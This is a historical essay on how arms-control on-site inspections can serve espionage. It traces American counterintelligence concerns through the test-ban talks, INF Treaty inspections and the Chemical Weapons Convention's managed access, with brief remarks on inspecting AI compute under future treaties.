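# Arms inspectors as spies: American counterintelligence fears, the UNSCOM affair and inspections of AI

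## What inspectors can learn beyond compliance

Arms control agreements often let one state send inspectors to another state's territory to check whether it keeps the agreement. These on-site inspections can also serve espionage, because the weapons in question are usually close to other things the host state wants to hide. The United States has both feared such espionage on its own soil and used inspections to spy abroad. As early as 1951, a CIA report on disarmament warned that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would raise the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US", according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). From 1991 to 1998, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. American intelligence used these inspections for its own purposes, as became public in 1999. The CIA penetrated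 inspection teams, Coe and Vaynman write, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Proposals to verify limits on artificial intelligence have revived the question of what else inspections can reveal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors who checked how much computing went into training an AI model might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do national-security work.

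### The steps of an inspection

Most inspection regimes have the same basic structure, which Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (1999). The host declares what it has and where, both sides agree on who may inspect, and rules set the timing, the permitted activities and the handling of confidential information. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, sets out this structure in unusual detail. The Federation of American Scientists publishes the treaty's inspection protocol.

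In a hypothetical inspection, country A sends ten inspectors to a missile plant in country B. The plant used to assemble a missile that a treaty now bans, and it still assembles a similar one that the treaty allows. A real plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had built the banned SS-20 and went on building the permitted SS-25, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history completed in 1993. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the gates and could not enter the plant, but the hypothetical team goes inside, under the rules that applied at other missile sites.

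B first declares the plant's location and the number of missiles there, so A learns something before anyone travels. A then gives B a list of up to 200 proposed inspectors, and B has 20 days to respond. B's counterintelligence officers, who detect and block intelligence collection by other states, check the names. When A decides on a visit, it announces the team's arrival, but in some types of inspection it names the site only between four and 48 hours after the team has landed. B then has nine hours to get the team there, which is enough time to lock up papers and cover machinery but, A hopes, too little to move a missile.

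At the airport, B's escorts examine the team's equipment and impound anything the inspectors could use for a purpose unrelated to the inspection. The escorts then go wherever the inspectors go. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, told reporters in Utah that his escorts would accompany Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

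Inside the plant, inspectors may look into a building, vehicle or crate only if it is large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launching equipment. They view missiles from the outside and may use measuring tapes, scales and radiation detectors. They may not take photographs themselves, but an escort takes any they request with the team's instant camera, and each side keeps a print. After 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agree to an extension, the team writes its report. The team leader and an escort both sign it, and B may add comments.

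### Four routes from inspection to espionage

Suppose first that everyone on the team is honest. An engineer walks through the assembly hall to check a large object under a cover. On her way she passes six half-finished missiles of the permitted type and a row of new machine tools. She can now make a fair estimate of how fast B builds lawful missiles, though she did not set out to learn this. Information that an inspector learns but that has no bearing on compliance is called collateral information. Vetting her would not have prevented this, but covering the machines or choosing another path might have. Later agreements developed that idea into managed access, which lets a host limit what inspectors see if it shows compliance in some other way.

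An intelligence officer on the team would walk through the same hall as the other inspectors, but he would know which machine tool matters, and over lunch he could look for a technician with debts. Coe and Vaynman say such an inspector could recruit sources, organise coups or gather targets for air strikes. The inspected state can object to his name if it knows who he is, but his career may not reveal that, because the same background suits both inspection and intelligence work. Lajoie had been the US Army's attaché in the Soviet Union, and Harahan counts other former attachés and Russian linguists among the agency's first inspectors and escorts. Part of an attaché's job is to gather information about foreign forces openly. A Soviet officer reading the list of inspectors therefore had reason to wonder whether they were spies, though none of this shows that they were. As a precaution of their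 own, the Americans had the director of the FBI choose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.

The equipment can also collect more data than the two sides agreed to. A's team brings an X-ray scanner to measure the length of a missile stage inside its canister. The scanner also produces an image of the interior, and if it stores that image, analysts at home can study features that the treaty does not cover. A real scanner, CargoScan, caused a similar dispute at Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans installed it to measure the length and diameter of second stages in railcars leaving the plant. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its storage of data on magnetic tape. The American site commander answered that the treaty and a later memorandum authorised the system, but the Federation reports that the Soviet side disagreed. The Soviet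 officials also complained about operating procedures and X-ray safety, so espionage was probably not their only worry.

Finally, information may leak after an inspection in which everyone at the plant behaved properly. The team goes home with measurements, photographs and the site diagram that B's escorts had to provide, and A's air force copies the diagram into a target folder. The secrecy clause in the 1987 protocol would not prevent this, because it only forbids inspectors to disclose what they learn without permission from the *inspecting* party, their own government. B also cannot read the inspectors' notes to see what they are taking away, because their papers have diplomatic protection.

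An international inspectorate puts another institution between the inspector and A's air force, but information can still reach the air force if inspectors also answer to a government at home. Many inspectorates use seconded inspectors, whom a national government lends and usually pays. Inspectorates may also need help from intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) notes that IAEA inspectors receive tips from these agencies about secret nuclear sites. The inspectors and the agencies are then already in contact, and a host has to trust that the inspectors don't pass information back.

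### Why fuller access cuts both ways

A single inspection can confirm only that, as ElBaradei put it, nothing forbidden appears to be going on at a particular place at a particular time. To learn more, inspectors have to see more rooms, more often and with less warning. But that access also exposes lawful secrets. For example, a rule that lets inspectors into every room large enough to hold a banned missile lets them in regardless of what else is there.

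Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model with two conditions. The first is that inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the gain from having an agreement rather than none, which the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the host could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses and punishment follows, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the reward that a cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheat hopes to gain. In a made-up example, the attempt costs almost nothing and succeeds one time in five, W − V is 10 and S is 4. Inspectors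 must then detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts. If W − V rises to 15, they must detect about 69 per cent.

The other condition limits how much access inspectors can have. Greater access improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The host foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. An agreement with inspections is possible only if less access is enough to deter cheating.

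The two levels depend on the weapon and the host country. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without touring much else. A ban on building the bombs could take inspectors into many military bases. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from visitors than one whose army runs the factories and whose government hides their condition. The ceiling can be high. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

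The trade-off also makes refusals hard to interpret. Suppose B will not open a locked building at the missile plant. B's officials will say that it contains secrets unrelated to the treaty, whether it hides a banned missile or a new and legal radar, though this will be true only of the radar. The refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheats refuse more often than honest hosts do. If nine in ten cheats and six in ten honest hosts would refuse, an inspector who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that B was cheating should raise that to about 27 per cent.

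Reluctance to cooperate can be a timely warning of possible violations, as ElBaradei believed, but it can also mislead badly, as it did in Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all of Iraq's obstruction concerned sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam personally. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

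A host may also resist inspection to hide an embarrassing weakness. Britain resisted when European governments discussed arms inspections in the early 1930s. The Admiralty worried that visitors would discover how far some of its stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard".

### The test-ban dispute, 1961–1963

The Soviet Union had the same fears about American inspectors, and those fears helped shape the first nuclear test ban. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water needed no on-site inspections. Underground tests were harder to monitor because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often maintained that three inspections a year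 were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the talks.

The United States had insisted on between 12 and 20 inspections a year. Its chief negotiator, Arthur Dean, later discussed a lower figure with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in two informal conversations without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away thinking that two to four would be enough. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept, and offered two or three. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy added that he had hoped for a matching Soviet move.

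Kennedy also responded to Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would spy on their way to a site. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution during the journey, provided that the inspectors could be sure they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and wrote that some arrangement could be worked out, but did not specify one. He also promised that the United States would not use the inspections to look for other information.

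Khrushchev had some reason to discount that promise. In a long conversation with the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, in July 1962, he kept returning to the U-2, the American spy plane that had flown over Soviet territory. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing how weak he was. If Thompson was right, inspectors who found the missiles could also have revealed that weakness by counting them.

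By early 1963 the Western demand had come down to seven inspections a year. In April the American and British ambassadors took Khrushchev a new proposal, reportedly for 30 inspections over seven years (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper story in Papers Past). That was slightly more than four a year, against a Soviet offer of two or three. Seismology alone can't easily explain so small a gap, and Daley argues that neither side's number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

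The bargaining ended on 15 July 1963, when Khrushchev received Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British minister Lord Hailsham in the Kremlin and refused to accept any inspections at all. When Harriman repeated that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Yet at the same meeting Khrushchev proposed that each side station inspectors at the other's railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no, which suggests that he would accept foreign inspectors as long as they stayed away from the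 missiles.

The negotiators turned to a treaty that needed no inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. According to the Office of the Historian, the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground tests that same month.

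## The 1987 missile treaty: Washington withdraws its own inspection demand

Khrushchev had refused even a few inspections because he expected the inspectors to spy. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, had accepted in principle the very broad inspections that the United States had proposed for the INF Treaty. American intelligence agencies then pressed their own government to withdraw the most intrusive parts of the proposal, because they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same rights in the United States.

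### The March proposal and the Soviet answer

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan had agreed in principle to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but each side could keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Some missiles, crews and factories would therefore stay legal, and a side that wanted to cheat could hide extra missiles among them.

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva presented a verification plan. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a secret history prepared for the Senate, sets out the plan's terms. Each side would declare its missile sites and open them to short-notice visits and continuous monitoring. Each could also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place where it suspected a violation, whether or not the other side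 had declared that place.

The plan exempted no sensitive sites. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to see the CIA's headquarters. The United States would then ask to see the KGB's in return, and the official expected neither side to ask because the Soviets had more to lose.

Moscow's acceptance surprised the Americans, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 14 April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than the United States was prepared for. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes a less generous Soviet position in Geneva. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out challenge inspections, and Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of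 their approach. But the draft did ask for access to private factories and to American bases in third countries. By June the Soviet side wanted to inspect American bases in every third country that had them.

Gorbachev may have accepted the principle before his officials had worked out the details, and some of the Soviet boldness may have been for show. But American officials could no longer count on a Soviet refusal.

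### The August retreat

In the last week of August 1987, American negotiators took a much narrower inspection plan to Geneva. Reagan had approved it over the weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. The plan dropped the demand for continuous inspection of Soviet plants that produced, assembled or maintained missiles, and sharply limited challenge inspections.

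Officials told the newspaper that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to prohibit challenge inspections wherever a visitor might see sensitive intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapon technology. The officials did not say which agency had which concern. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and the Department of Energy is responsible for making nuclear warheads, which suggests that the NSA was worried about the equipment and the Department of Energy about the weapon technology. The FBI would have had to watch the visitors. Britain and West Germany, which both had American missiles on their soil, objected to Soviet challenge inspections of suspected missile sites near their own sensitive bases.

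The officials' second reason was that a worldwide ban would be easier to verify. In July Gorbachev had agreed to give up the last 100 warheads, along with all shorter-range missiles down to a range of 500 kilometres. Both sides would have to close the assembly and maintenance plants for these missiles, which would make a secret force harder to keep.

Contemporary reporting suggests that the agencies had not thought hard about reciprocity until it became likely. According to Time, some hard-liners had valued the original demand as a way of getting the Soviets to reject a treaty, whereas the FBI, the CIA and some allies resisted it because they feared that the Soviets would agree. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors walking through a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Martin Marietta was high on a list of Soviet intelligence's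 American targets, as was General Dynamics, which made cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared*. The list came from information about the technology the Soviets wanted, which a KGB official secretly working for France had supplied in the early 1980s.

The secret history for the Senate gives a different order of events and names no agency. In its account, the worldwide ban came first and led American officials to reconsider challenge inspections. They weighed the benefit for verification against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States, and decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

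The worldwide ban was more than a pretext. American negotiators had been telling the Soviets since April, months before the retreat, that a total ban would simplify verification. In December 1987 Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, reported that the Soviets had agreed in principle to challenge inspections in a future treaty on long-range missiles. In his speech, which is in the file released with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze explained that such a treaty would need challenge inspections because it would limit missiles without banning them.

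Still, the smaller benefit alone was no reason to give up the right to inspect. The right would also have given Soviet inspectors access to American sites. Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors that right was not in the American interest.

### What the treaty allowed

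In October, the Soviets proposed some of the inspections that Washington had stopped demanding in August. The two sides had agreed to ban production of the missiles, and American officials no longer thought inspectors at factory gates were essential. Then the Soviets disclosed that the first stages of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike. They proposed that American inspectors continuously monitor the gates at Votkinsk, and the United States in turn opened a plant at Magna, Utah, to the same monitoring.

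The Soviets were more cautious on other points than Gorbachev's offers had implied. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they at first resisted short-notice inspections and wanted inspectors only to count the missiles that the host country showed them. American negotiators insisted on the right to search for hidden missiles, and the Soviets eventually agreed.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it let the Americans inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and let the Soviets inspect 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. Inspectors could check the declared numbers, watch the destruction of missiles, confirm that sites had closed and return at short notice. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant for as long as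 13 years.

Neither side could demand to see an undeclared site. Inspectors could not enter SS-25 bases. Instead, up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs and bring out the missiles so that American satellites could check for SS-20s. In the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), Reagan assured the Senate that the short-notice inspections would help to verify Soviet compliance while protecting "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities".

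### Did the retreat weaken verification?

Conservatives who normally supported Reagan worried about verification. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Verification Issue*, Dewey (1987) called verification perhaps the most critical element of any new treaty. James Hackett, an arms control expert also at Heritage, complained to *Time* that the new proposals did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat. Senator Orrin Hatch, usually a White House ally, expected an outcry for stronger measures.

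Their objection makes sense because a government that wants to keep a banned missile is unlikely to leave it at a site on the inspectors' list. American officials also disagreed about how many SS-20s existed. The Soviets had declared 650, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate, according to a February 1988 press report in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech. Any undeclared missiles could have been in places that American inspectors had no right to visit.

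Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. But he argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being detected, and that the missiles would have little military value without those things. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the ban reduced the potential gain from cheating, so inspectors did not need to catch as large a share of attempts.

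This argument is stronger for a large secret force than for ten missiles in a warehouse, since a few old missiles might still fly without tests. But ten missiles would have added little to Soviet power. The treaty did not cover the two countries' long-range arsenals, which together held roughly 24,000 warheads.

It is harder to judge how much the agencies gained. They had plausible targets to protect, but none of the public accounts includes an estimate of what Soviet inspectors would have learned or how much escorts and covers could have hidden. The trade looks reasonable for a total ban on one class of missile, but it was less attractive as a precedent. Time reported that some supporters of arms control were disappointed because strict inspections could have served as a model for other treaties. The United States later made a similar retreat in the chemical weapons talks. The Senate approved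 the missile treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988.

### Rehearsals and counterintelligence

The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. Congress later found, in a provision reproduced by Justia, that placing the agency within the Defense Department had helped protect "sensitive national security assets".

Before any Soviet team arrived, the agency held practice inspections at all 31 American sites. They began on 7 April 1988 at Greenham Common, a cruise missile base in England. Two senior officers wanted to postpone them, but the agency's director, General Lajoie, refused. According to Harahan's official history, the Americans who played the inspectors spoke Russian, used the site diagrams from the treaty and usually went over the whole site twice, always accompanied by escorts. Local staff learned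 what Soviet inspectors could demand and practised protecting secrets at each step.

American officials also practised refusing requests for information. During a rehearsal for the press at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, a Soviet reporter asked where the army kept the nuclear warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*, Colonel Thomas Brown, who managed the Pershing missile programme, replied that the treaty did not cover them. "You're not entitled to see them, and I'm not obliged to discuss them," he said.

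Edward Curran, a senior FBI agent, was the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. His recruits included Scott Ritter, a young Marine intelligence officer who later became a UN inspector in Iraq. Ritter describes the work in his Truthdig memoir, *Arms Control, With a Heart*, which he wrote thirty years later and which gets some dates wrong. The FBI handled counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States, and Ritter coordinated with its Salt Lake City office on whether the two sides were treating each other's inspectors the same way.

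His larger concern was that the Soviets might recruit Americans. The agency thought this unlikely on short inspections, where team members stayed close together. But inspectors at Votkinsk would live among Soviet citizens for long periods. Ritter drew up a plan for random lie-detector tests and three extra counterintelligence officers who would take turns at the site. The Secretary of Defense approved it, but Colonel Douglas Englund, who shared command of the Votkinsk operation, called it lunacy. Lajoie settled the quarrel by taking one test himself and then quietly ending the testing programme. The three posts survived, but Englund chose the officers and they reported to him.

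Besides former attachés, the agency had several officers who, Ritter writes, had served in the American military mission in Potsdam, whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces in East Germany. Lajoie commanded the mission in 1985, when a Soviet sentry shot one of its officers dead.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Soviets chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City, for permanent monitoring. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles, until June 1987, and it was still making other motors. It became the only American defence plant ever placed under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

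The inspectors stayed outside the factory. The agency and the company put a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the Pershing motors had been made. The government then built a single exit road for vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile or the first stage of a Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors could watch every exit, walk along the fence and check large loads. They used a tape and a measuring rod to see whether a load exceeded the dimensions of the Pershing stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter.

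This addressed much of the Pentagon's worry about visitors in a missile factory, because inspectors at a gate see what leaves the plant but not how workers make it. They could still learn some incidental information, such as how many large motors of other types came out.

The first 22 inspectors, led by Colonel Anatoly Samarin, landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988 and started work on 5 July, after the American holiday. By then 70 Soviet inspectors were at six sites in four western states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). At Magna the hosts had trained every employee and senior manager in the treaty and in security precautions. In late July the Soviets flew in a prefabricated building and two booths for their monitoring post, and American officials inspected the structures at the airport before taking them to the plant.

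The inspectors were also restricted after work. People in Utah sent many invitations, and Samarin decided which to accept. His team spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, always with American transport and escorts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules barred visits to private homes. In 1989 the inspectors moved into a new housing complex with a swimming pool and tennis court. The Americans had built it, and the treaty required the Soviets to pay for it.

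In the first year under the treaty, the United States carried out 245 inspection missions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the Soviet Union carried out 97 in the United States and Western Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

### The CargoScan dispute

At Votkinsk, it was the Soviets who worried about collateral information. The treaty let American inspectors use CargoScan, an X-ray scanner, to tell SS-20s from SS-25s inside closed railcars. Soviet officials questioned its tape storage in February 1990. The Soviets had the right to install a similar machine at Magna but chose not to. Washington did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until CargoScan worked. Senator Jesse Helms and other conservatives treated the delays as grounds for abandoning the treaty, though Ritter, writing in Truthdig, blames most of them on late American paperwork and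 equipment.

On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Soviets had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready and would not let the Americans use it. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a climate-controlled building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days. On the evening of 9 March Soviet officials announced that they were moving the railcar out. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the missile's canister photographed, and the Soviets opened it at his request. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, after inspectors had checked their railcars by hand.

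Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk on the scanner and its procedures. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan make the measurements previously agreed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars. The Federation of American Scientists does not specify the changes or explain what happened to the tapes.

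Its account also records no Soviet complaint that the images would expose the SS-25's design. But the treaty did not limit the SS-25, a modern long-range missile, and a wish to protect its secrets would explain the objection to tape storage better than concern about X-ray safety would.

### What is known of Soviet espionage

No Soviet inspector is publicly known to have spied during an INF inspection, though American officials expected it. In 1988 ten Soviet inspectors made their first visit to the General Dynamics plant in San Diego, which had once made launch systems for cruise missiles. An Air Force spokesman said they had "the run of the place". A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that the FBI would be watching and that the visitors would be ten of the KGB's best agents. The official offered no evidence, and the newspaper reported no attempt to steal anything or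 recruit anyone.

The absence of a known case does not prove that none occurred. The FBI may have kept one secret, and an inspector who only looked around carefully would have left no evidence. Alternatively, the escorts and fences may have worked, or Soviet intelligence may have seen little reason to risk a scandal over the treaty when it had other sources. The Soviets were already using the roof of their San Francisco consulate to intercept telephone calls from as far away as Silicon Valley, and their satellites regularly photographed California's defence plants.

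## Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors went only to sites on a list. To enforce a ban on chemical weapons, they need access to other sites too, because a country that has already made nerve agent can keep it in a small, ordinary-looking building. Storing undeclared stocks is probably the easiest serious violation to commit, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), a report written to help senators decide whether to ratify the ban.

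The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. Washington had withdrawn its demand for such a right from the missile talks, but the 1987 proposal lacked the Convention's provision for managed access. This provision lets the host hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons if it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is keeping the ban. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, and not for the accusing government.

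### How managed access arose

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors visit suspect sites at any time, without the host being able to refuse. The United States held to this position longer in the chemical talks than in the missile talks. In July 1991, with Bush now president, it gave up the demand and joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing that hosts could negotiate how much inspectors saw. The Clinton administration later told the Senate committee that the final rules largely follow what the United States proposed.

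Britain had already tested the methods that made this compromise possible. By the end of 1990 it had held six practice challenge inspections, which Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, described from the hosts' side in *Inspections on Request*. Negotiators then still expected that a member could ask to see anything from a chemical plant to a military command centre, and that the host could not refuse. Cooper thought it pointless even to deny that a secret site existed once another government had asked to inspect it.

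The early exercises went badly. Hosts granted access little by little, and the inspectors grew frustrated, especially when they had argued their way into a building and found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more. Cooper concluded that a host should decide in advance on the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that it had to hide. It could start with a restrictive offer and allow more access until it reached that limit. Being helpful was also in the host's interest, because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and so see less.

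The British then devised random selective access, in which the host limits how many places the inspectors enter but lets them choose which. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could pick 20 per cent of the visible bunkers. They waited outside while staff covered the sensitive features of the weapons, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing away. The inspectors could see that the hosts had not known their choice in advance, but they did not learn how many weapons the station held.

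The hosts used the same method in a building at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. They divided it into about 40 zones, which did not always follow the walls, and again offered access to 20 per cent of them. Inside the chosen zones they covered sensitive objects, but only those too small to contain anything relevant to the ban. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team still could not work out what the building was for, or what materials it handled and in what quantities.

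Cooper overstated the case in writing that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. If a cheat hides nerve agent in one of 40 zones and the inspectors choose eight, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If the cheat spreads the agent over five zones, the chance rises to about 69 per cent. Random selection is therefore better at exposing a large stockpile than a few drums. A cheat would rather avoid even a 20 per cent risk of exposure, but might gladly accept it if the alternative were to let inspectors into every zone.

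The exercises also didn't test whether inspectors could find hidden chemical weapons. Cooper describes how well the hosts protected their secrets, but doesn't describe any exercise in which the hosts had hidden such weapons.

Managed access predates the UNSCOM affair. Cooper's account appeared in December 1990, four months before the UN Security Council created UNSCOM and eight years before the public learned that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy. The inventors of managed access were not responding to a particular scandal. They wanted to protect secrets from any foreign visitor, even an honest one.

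### A challenge inspection, step by step

Suppose country A receives a tip about a hangar at a remote airfield in country B. Satellite pictures show guards, tanker lorries and large ventilation ducts, and A suspects that B is storing nerve agent there. The hangar actually contains a secret stealth aircraft, and the lorries bring solvents for its coating.

Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex sets the timetable for challenge inspections. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

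| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| B learns which site A wants inspected | at least 12 hours before the team lands |
| B starts to record vehicles leaving the site | within 12 hours after landing |
| B accepts A's perimeter or proposes another | within 24 hours after landing |
| The team reaches the perimeter | within 36 hours after landing |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
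| The team gets access inside the perimeter | within 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | after 84 hours, unless B agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | within 72 hours of its return |
| B receives the draft final report | within 20 days of the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | within 30 days of the inspection |

A sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. A must say which rule it thinks B has broken and on what evidence. The Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours, and B may not vote. The United States had not wanted the Council to have a vote, because it feared that other countries would block American requests. Other governments wanted some protection against malicious requests, and the high threshold was the compromise. The Senate committee saw that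 the United States could not rely on the vote to stop an unjustified inspection of an American site.

The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may come from the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may send its own observer, who can talk to that state's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team. To the inspected state, the observer is the most obvious intelligence risk because he openly reports to the accusing state, but he sees only as much of the site as the inspected state allows.

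The two sides then negotiate the perimeter. A has drawn a line around the hangar and its fence, at least ten metres outside both. B may propose a different line, as long as it encloses the whole of A's. A wider line is useful to B because the inspectors may wipe surfaces and sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide just outside the line, and samples taken farther from the hangar are likely to contain less material from it. If the two sides cannot agree, B's line becomes final.

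While they argue, B must record every vehicle that leaves. When the inspectors arrive, they take over the recording and may also search departing vehicles, although B may limit what they see inside. They may not search people or private cars.

Because B has not declared the hangar to the OPCW, it can make the inspectors wait until the fifth day after it learned which site they wanted. At a declared site, the team would have to reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and in most cases B would have to begin giving access after no more than three hours of briefing.

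### What B may hide, and what it owes in return

B's staff use the time to clear the offices of drawings and flight schedules, log off the computers and switch off the displays on the test equipment. This hides little that the inspectors need, unless the papers would have shown purchases of chemicals for making nerve agent.

Staff also cover the aircraft and some of the equipment around it. A loose sheet would reveal the wingspan and rough outline, so B puts a frame under it. The inspectors now have a more serious problem, because a covered space the size of an aircraft could hide many drums.

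A cloth wiped across the hangar floor to take a sample would pick up traces of the secret coating, and a full laboratory analysis might show what the coating contains. B can insist that the inspectors test only for the chemicals on the Convention's three lists, known as schedules, and for the substances they break down into. The inspectors would then learn only whether a listed chemical is present. An information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret but displays only an agreed answer, works on the same principle.

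The building also has 30 storerooms. B offers random selection, and the inspectors choose six. B also asks that only one inspector enter the bay where technicians apply the coating, a restriction the Convention reserves for exceptional cases. Fewer foreigners then see the bay, but the other inspectors have to rely on their colleague's account of it.

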